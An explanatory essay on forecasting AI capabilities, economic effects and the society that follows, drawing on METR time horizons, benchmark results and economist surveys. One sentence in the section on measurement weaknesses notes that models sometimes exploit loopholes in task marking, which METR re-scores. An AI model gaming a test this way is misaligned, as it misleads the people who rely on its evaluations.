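# The world after transformative AI: strong predictions about narrow capabilities, and where disagreement about the longer future begins

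## What is being forecast: capabilities, economic effects and the world afterwards

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover several subjects. Some are about what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, such as prove a certain class of theorem or repair a certain class of software fault. Others are about output, employment and pay in an economy that uses such systems. Longer-term forecasts are about who would own most of what an automated economy produces and whether people would still direct the institutions they live under. Public argument tends not to distinguish between these subjects, and someone who expects very capable AI within a few years often gets credit or blame for a view about the economy that they may not hold.

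A *capability forecast* predicts that an AI system will be able to do a stated task, at a stated standard, by a stated date. It is a *narrow but strong prediction* if it covers one kind of task but claims expert performance or better. The claim is narrow, but the system that fulfils it may be able to do many other things. An *impact forecast* predicts how AI will change measured quantities such as output, employment or wealth shares. Forecasts of the *world afterwards* describe society after *transformative AI*, which usually means AI that has changed society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasts of the world afterwards are nearly always *conditional forecasts*, which predict one thing on the assumption that another has already happened.

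The field's best-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), covers more than one of these kinds of forecast. It loosely means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, but definitions differ enough to change a forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Because the median human cannot write production software, a system could meet the DeepMind definition and still be useless as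 a software engineer, although Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, so a date for it already includes assumptions about adoption and growth.

### One job, followed along the chain

Five questions connect the three kinds of forecast: what AI can do, how widely it is used, how much the economy grows, how income is divided, and who controls institutions. An AI system that does a software engineer's whole job illustrates how these questions differ.

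The first link is whether the system can do the whole job. An engineer writes code, but also works out what a customer wants, navigates a large, old codebase, and agrees changes with colleagues. Sarma and colleagues think it is hard to extrapolate even from coding ability to developer productivity, because coding benchmarks leave out most of this work. A common measure, the *time horizon* (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate), captures some of the difference between a short exercise and a week's project.

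If the system passes, the next question is how much software work employers hand to it, and how quickly. This is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from first availability into routine use. A bank, for example, has to decide who is responsible for a failure and who checks the changes, and it may need a regulator's consent. Some economic models treat capability and diffusion separately. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), AI capability determines which tasks firms could automate, while the fraction they do automate follows a separate S-shaped curve. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a less obvious reason for delay. Copies of one AI model share the same weak spots, whereas engineers have different ones, so a well-assembled human team can outcompete an AI that is more competent than the team's individual members. The paper presents this as a consequence of its assumptions,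 not an empirical forecast, but it suggests one way capability could rise fast while the economy changes little.

The third link is growth. If most firms use the system, software becomes cheaper, but the country may not produce much more as a result. A hospital with free software still needs nurses and beds. Economists call a task like nursing a *bottleneck task* because it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Genewein and colleagues expect that many cognitive tasks may still need humans, which would make those tasks bottlenecks. Their forecast of cheap, plentiful machine cognition is bold, but they add that predicting its effect on the economy and jobs "requires further assumptions".

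The next question is how income is divided. Whether the remaining engineers earn more or less depends largely on demand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), employment or wages can rise where demand for the output grows at least as fast as productivity, but where demand does not expand, firms may produce the same amount with fewer people. Engineers' pay also includes a premium for scarce expertise. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence*, AI removes that premium because anyone who pays for the computing power can copy the expertise. The money could then go to the AI developer, to the owners of the chips, or to customers through lower prices. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI investment is a financial bubble, argues that if the gains go to customers, share prices may overstate what the suppliers will keep. The *labour share*, the fraction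 of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, summarises how income is divided.

The last link is control, which is a political question. If AI writes and maintains the software of tax offices, banks and armies, and few people can still read it, it is unclear whether officials could refuse or reverse a change. It is also unclear whether a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour would keep paying attention to them. *Gradual disempowerment* is the term for a loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture that happens as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden seizure of power.

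Economic effects can in turn shape capabilities, because revenue from use pays for the next round of development. Some capabilities also matter before they have any economic effect. Sarma and colleagues note that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it.

### The same capability forecast and a twelvefold difference

Two invented forecasters show how far opinions can part between the first link and the third. Both expect AI to be able to do tasks worth 5% of gross domestic product (GDP). The cautious forecaster expects firms to use AI for 20% of those tasks and to save 30% of the cost where they do. The bullish forecaster expects 90% use and an 80% saving. A simple cost-share rule multiplies the numbers:

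gain in output ≈ share of GDP in the tasks × share of those tasks done by AI × cost saving per task

- Cautious: 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003, a gain of 0.3% of GDP.
- Bullish: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036, a gain of 3.6% of GDP.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. They show that two people who agree completely about capability can differ by a factor of twelve about its economic effect. Their assumptions about adoption differ by a factor of 4.5, and their assumptions about the cost saving differ by a factor of about 2.7.

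The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives typical productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled studies of AI and 15–30% in most real workplaces. A 30% cost saving means about 43% more work for the same money, which is within the range for controlled studies but above the usual workplace result. An 80% saving means five times the work for the same money, which is far above both ranges. The bullish forecaster therefore cannot be reasoning from trials in which AI assists a worker, and must expect AI to do the work instead.

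Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting, holds that a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total productivity by the gain times the activity's share of output. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied a version of this rule to published estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. Its working-paper version put the result at no more than 0.66% of extra total factor productivity (the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output) over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same kind of formula with an exposed task share of 19.9%, a productivity effect of 175.1% projected from experiments with successive models, and a labour share of costs of 57%. Multiplying these gives a GDP gain of about 19.9% over ten years, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's ceiling, though his figure is for total factor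 productivity rather than GDP. None of the three inputs is a rate of adoption, so the larger estimate in effect assumes that firms use AI wherever it applies.

The larger estimate has a further problem because the formula holds only for small changes, which is the method's main limitation. When a gain is small, treating it as a rise in productivity or as a fall in cost makes little difference, since 10% more output per hour means about 9% less labour per unit. But if 175.1% is read as a rise in output per hour, it cuts the labour needed for each unit by about 64%, and using 64% in the formula reduces the gain from 19.9% to about 7.2%.

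Large changes also alter the shares that the formula multiplies by. The bullish forecaster expects work that makes up 4.5% of the economy to become 80% cheaper. If people keep buying goods in the same proportions, output rises by about 3.7%, close to the formula's answer. If they buy so much more of the cheaper output that its share of spending stays constant, output rises by about 7.5%. For the cautious forecaster, the same two assumptions give 0.30% and 0.36%, so the choice between them matters little.

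Even 3.6% over a decade is modest, at about a third of a percentage point a year. This arithmetic rules out *explosive growth*, which economists often define as 30% a year or more, unless AI takes over most tasks or speeds up research itself, and the formula fails in those cases. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *contra acemoglu on ai*, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. One of these is faster research, which it says could double the rate of productivity growth even under fairly mild assumptions. Acemoglu does leave these channels out, but the doubling is a conjecture. Better data would help with the channels that the formula does include. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) observes that estimates of this type depend on how the gains vary across tasks and firms, which researchers have rarely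 estimated directly.

### How the kinds of forecast differ

The difficulty of forecasting grows along the chain, for several separate reasons.

| | Capability forecast | Impact forecast | Forecast of the world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a dated test resolve it? | Usually, if the forecaster states the task and standard in advance | In part; the statistics arrive late and their cause is open to dispute | Seldom within a useful time |
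| Does a trend series exist? | Yes, though most are short | Yes for output, jobs and wages, but AI's own contribution is hard to isolate | Only for fragments, such as the labour share |
| Do choices and the forecast itself alter the outcome? | Yes, mainly through investment | Yes, through adoption, law, training and pay | Yes, to the greatest degree |
| Does the answer depend on values? | Little, once the standard is set | Somewhat | Often |

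A company could test the AI software engineer by giving it a month of real work it had never seen and having senior staff judge the results without knowing who produced them. Effects on employment are harder to test. If the number of programmers fell by a fifth, economists would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates and earlier over-hiring. A lack of change would be no easier to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that weak aggregate effects fit both slow integration and the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the benefits of a new technology appear.

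Forecasts also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The industry adopted it as a plan, and firms invested to keep up with it. A forecast of AI capabilities can likewise help to fulfil itself by attracting investment. Forecasts of economic effects can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. A confident prediction that programming jobs will vanish might persuade students to avoid the subject, which would leave employers short of engineers and keep wages up. It might also persuade employers to stop hiring before the technology is ready.

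Judging forecasts about the world after transformative AI involves values as well as facts. Whether a system fixes a fault is a factual question once the parties agree on a standard. But suppose most people live comfortably on transfers from a small class of owners, or ministers nearly always accept an AI's advice. Two observers might agree on every fact about such a society and still disagree about whether its people had kept control of it, or had done well.

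### What forecasters have mostly studied

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability *exists*, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* then puts it into widely used products and workflows. *Societal transformation* covers everything after that, and begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

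A review that RAND published in April 2026 covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and the extrapolation of measured trends. It finds that most of these methods forecast the demonstration of a capability, and that fewer directly forecast deployment or social change. The evidence about the future of AI is therefore most plentiful for capabilities. A claim about wages or political power also needs evidence about how those capabilities will be deployed and what effects their deployment will have.

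The finding is an expert judgement, not a count. Sarma and colleagues state that their review is not systematic and that language models drafted most of the prose, while researchers directed the work and checked the citations. Other parts of the review support the finding, however. They rate several signals about AI timelines for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the signals are. They rate trends in computing power high. They rate forecasts of economic impact low, because the disciplines have reached no consensus and it is unclear how AI will spread. They also give a low rating to predictions of a specific year for AGI, so the weakness is not confined to economics.

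The review also identifies a group it calls "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later, because of regulation, the slow pace of manufacturing and robotics, or the cost of reorganising firms. Their views are good evidence that opinions about AI do not fit on a single scale from optimist to sceptic.

### Rival assumptions about technological change

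Differences in definition and target explain only part of the dispute. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, set aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it would transform society at all. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology.

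Fisher and Severini call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics, and divide each by how much certainty its members claim. Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is inevitable, and weak ones that it is probable. Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but expect a different trajectory. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions, or think that nearer problems deserve the attention. Fisher and Severini say these positions rest on three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what time frame suits a technological prediction, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate.

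The argument between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis illustrates the second and third. Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known proponent of a technological "singularity", holds that each technology levels off but that successive technologies together produce exponential growth. Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, replies that anything under competitive pressure meets limits, so what looks exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when growth levels off. Data from the steep part of the curve cannot show which of them is right. Assuming an S-curve is more cautious, but it does not guarantee a better forecast. Modis once fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but the American figure has since reached about 92%.

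Fisher and Severini restate the third question as whether innovations grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. If bottlenecks grow faster, each advance costs more than the last and the economy stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, growth continues much as before. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one cheaper, the outcome Kurzweil expects.

This account is persuasive about the far end of the chain but weaker about the near end. It rests on a reading of prominent writers rather than a sample of forecasters, and its text dates from January 2025. An employer can replace an engineer without deciding whether the replacement is truly intelligent, so the first of the three questions need not arise in an impact forecast. Measurement can partly answer the third. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years,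 although a record of human research cannot show what happens once AI does much of the work. The choice of time frame may be the main reason the camps remain divided. Acemoglu, as Fisher and Severini note, limits his estimate to ten years, and he is sceptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research. Someone who forecasts only the next ten years and someone whose forecast starts thirty years from now can both stay confident without making conflicting predictions.

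Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful that evidence can help resolve the dispute. They break it into *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger matter, and say what observation would help to resolve each one. But they concede that resolving the question of how fast AI will diffuse may require seeing how systems far more capable than today's fare against real obstacles to deployment.

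Fisher and Severini warn that companies and states that think AGI is inevitable have strong reasons to try to reach it first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The argument applies most directly to capabilities, which money and effort can advance. It applies less to the economic and social effects that follow, because a laboratory's conviction cannot by itself make a hospital reorganise its wards or a legislature change its tax code.

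## How strong predictions about narrow capabilities are made and how they have fared

Most capability forecasts assume that a measured trend will continue, but it is hard to find a scale that lasts long enough to show one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems usually soon get nearly everything right on a new benchmark (a standard test of AI capabilities), researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare the old scores with the new. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addresses this problem by grading each task by how long a skilled human needs to do it. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has called the resulting measure, the time horizon, the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable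 AI.

### From test scores to a date

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the rest it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can work through many steps, then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

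p = 1 / (1 + (L / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, L is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when L equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

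METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the starting horizon, t is the number of months elapsed, and d is the doubling time in months. Kwa and colleagues estimated d at about seven months for the period since 2019, and thought growth might have sped up in 2024. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

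Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, they would reach 768 hours (12 × 2^6), or about 19 forty-hour weeks, after two more years. If they double every seven months, they would reach about 129 hours (12 × 2^(24/7)), or just over three forty-hour weeks. The starting value is even less certain than the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

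| Horizon in February 2026 | February 2028, four-month doubling | February 2028, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 320 hours | 54 hours |
| 12 hours | 768 hours | 129 hours |
| 66 hours | 4,224 hours | 711 hours |

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 13, compared with a factor of six from the choice of doubling time. Even at the faster rate, models need about 15 months to improve by a factor of 13, so a predicted date for month-long tasks could be wrong by a year even if the trend holds. Published ranges do not always include this error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend line to tasks that take a working week, month or year and gives a range of dates for each, but the ranges reflect only which models the analysis included, not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation, "not a forecast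 of product replacement".

Forecasters also choose the shape of the curve. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR did not adopt an S-curve because it had seen no slowing and because data from the steep part of an S-curve cannot show where growth will level off. The same problem arose in the argument between Kurzweil and Modis.

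### The record so far

Time horizons grew faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would give about five hours by February 2026. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice that, although its wide interval extended down to five hours.

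The same paper projected that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would be able to finish month-long test tasks around the middle of 2027, well before 2030. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but on the reported figures it had not slowed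 by November 2026.

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. People can solve it completely, but the best model scored about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026. Using its standard setup, the foundation measured scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

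Attention in mathematics has since moved to open problems. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to judge whether the formal statement being proved correctly expresses the original problem.

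Several forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers with data up to April 2026 also forecast the length of tasks that models can do without writing out intermediate reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, the same researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and put its horizon at probably 15–40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*). The range is wide because their tests were almost too easy for Astra, but the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone was 30 minutes. People close to the field also underestimated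 how much AI would speed up AI research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 15–30% this year, while METR's investigation of Anthropic put it at about double. These cases are not a random sample, since forecasts that models have already overtaken attract more notice than those still pending.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster near-term progress than occurred. Commenters on a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), checked its predictions when GPT-5 came out. One noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% that summer on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published, so models had made about half the predicted gain. Another commenter checked the 80% horizon,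 the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The scenario's steepest curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, only months later than the curve predicted.

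By late 2026, AI 2027 had become less accurate. Naam notes that its fast version had models completing tasks several months long by then, compared with about a week in METR's tests. Zvi considers events several months ahead of the scenario, but he judges by how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Whether events are ahead of or behind the scenario therefore depends on which of its variables one checks. Its creators have since revised their forecasts.

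### Amodei's prediction about software engineers

On 20 January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told The Economist in an interview at Davos that AI might be doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. The twelve months end on 20 January 2027. He added that he was not completely certain about the speed, according to Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*. Amodei was forecasting a capability, but the headlines turned it into a forecast about jobs, as in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

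Models have come closest to the forecast in writing code, and they were already writing most of Anthropic's code before Amodei spoke. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, said in January that "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. The bold part of the forecast was that models would do the work end to end, including deciding what to build and whether it works.

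OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best evidence on how well AI agents do research, because it covers real tasks inside an AI company. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

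The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to Amodei, but not decisive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and that human researchers remained in control of the process. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

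On this evidence, models were not doing most of a software engineer's job from start to finish by early December 2026, let alone all of it. The forecast still has several weeks to run, and OpenAI's figures stop in October and describe research staff rather than ordinary software teams. Amodei never set a standard for judging the forecast, and someone who counted only the share of code that models write could already call it correct.

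In *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, Munis (2026) reports that Cherny went further in February and suggested that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year. This impact forecast looks almost certain to fail. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. That is a remarkable share to give up for a tool, but it would leave most of the team in place.

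### Weaknesses in the measurements

METR's tests became too easy for the strongest models in 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. The January version, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its limit. In May METR added a warning that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

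Choices in the analysis also matter more near this ceiling. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, treats the whole curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% figure. The November update eased the shortage of hard tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new long tasks as estimates, and any error in them would also make the horizon wrong.

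Scores also vary with the test setup. The ARC Prize Foundation recorded two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and then 99.9% with a setup that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A forecast that "AI will pass ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" is true or false depending on which setup counts. METR faces a milder version of this problem because it chooses the software that connects each model to its tools, and its reviewers re-score runs in which a model exploited a loophole in the marking.

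Faulty questions are another source of error. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test, though errors on that scale could explain only part of the rise. In SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the software test, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about a sixth of the full set, which makes it harder to say what reaching AI 2027's target of 85% would have meant.

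The most common objection concerns reliability. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Extending the logistic curve through those two values gives about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%, although METR cautions that it cannot measure the 99% level accurately. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, a stricter standard delays the predicted date but does not change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, the gap between GPT-5's two horizons is about ten months of progress.

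Data from real work cast some doubt on that answer. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's series gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of real-work tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

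OpenAI's published success rates for two groups of tasks allow a rough check. Fitting a logistic curve to them gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are imprecise because each curve is fitted to only two points, and neither group includes tasks as short as 13 to 16 minutes. But the calculation suggests that METR's trend and Naam's criticism could both be right, because agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

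METR's original tasks are also limited to those with answers that a program can mark. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this leaves out open-ended work and value judgements, and that few of the tasks penalise mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on automatically marked tasks, so the trend may partly reflect the choice of test. The November update partly supports this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

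### What a capability forecast leaves open about use

A time horizon does not measure what an AI agent's work costs, so METR has proposed a separate measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human effort costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. People were therefore still better value for all but small improvements, though newer models may do better.

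A horizon also doesn't measure how much work people must do before and after the model's part. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas an employer often has only a vague idea of what is wrong. Zvi finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted, so it is most useful to people who can set a problem up carefully.

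Someone also has to check the agent's work, which reduces the time it saves. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task that takes an engineer eight hours, and the engineer does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes one hour, the expected human time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, a saving of three. If checking takes four hours, as it might for a change to a bank's payment system, the expected time is eight hours and the agent saves nothing, even though its time horizon is the same.

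## Survey evidence on where expert disagreement begins

Forecasters who disagree about growth may disagree about AI's capabilities, its economic effects or both, and a growth rate alone does not show which. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen such forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly about how fast AI capabilities would improve, and much less about how quickly firms would adopt AI or how well its output could replace human work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested that claim with a survey and concluded the opposite.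 Their result holds up fairly well for the people they surveyed, but it depends on those people expecting rather small effects from even very capable AI.

### How the survey separates the two questions

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The company staff worked for frontier model developers and heavily funded startups. Most results combine them with the policy researchers as 52 "AI experts". The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

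Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and it compresses years of research into months or days.

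A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions did not cover how widely people used the AI, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation, social norms or technical integration could delay its use.

Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming anything about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn had come true. The first forecasts are *unconditional* and reflect everything the respondent believes. The second hold AI capability roughly fixed, so if two people still disagree, the cause should be something other than their views on AI capability.

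### Large advances in AI, modest changes in growth

The average economist gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study, reports that AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, compared with 61% for economists.

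The median forecasts for the middle of the century were as follows.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
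| Wealth held by the richest tenth 2050, unconditional | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The unconditional growth forecasts are higher than most official ones, which typically put long-run growth at about 1.7%. The economists' rapid-scenario rate is about a percentage point higher still, and would bring the American economy to $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their unconditional forecast. No group's median was close to explosive growth. For comparison, American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

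Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Most of the groups expect ageing and other trends to lower it regardless of AI. To isolate the part due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). Among about 270 million adults, the gap of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which they rounded down to 10 million. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too.

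Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce labour's share of output from about 55% to 45% by 2050, and AI experts expected 40%. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of national wealth, a level last seen in 1939. But economists still forecast that median household income, after inflation, would rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with $93,000 when they did not assume a particular pace of progress.

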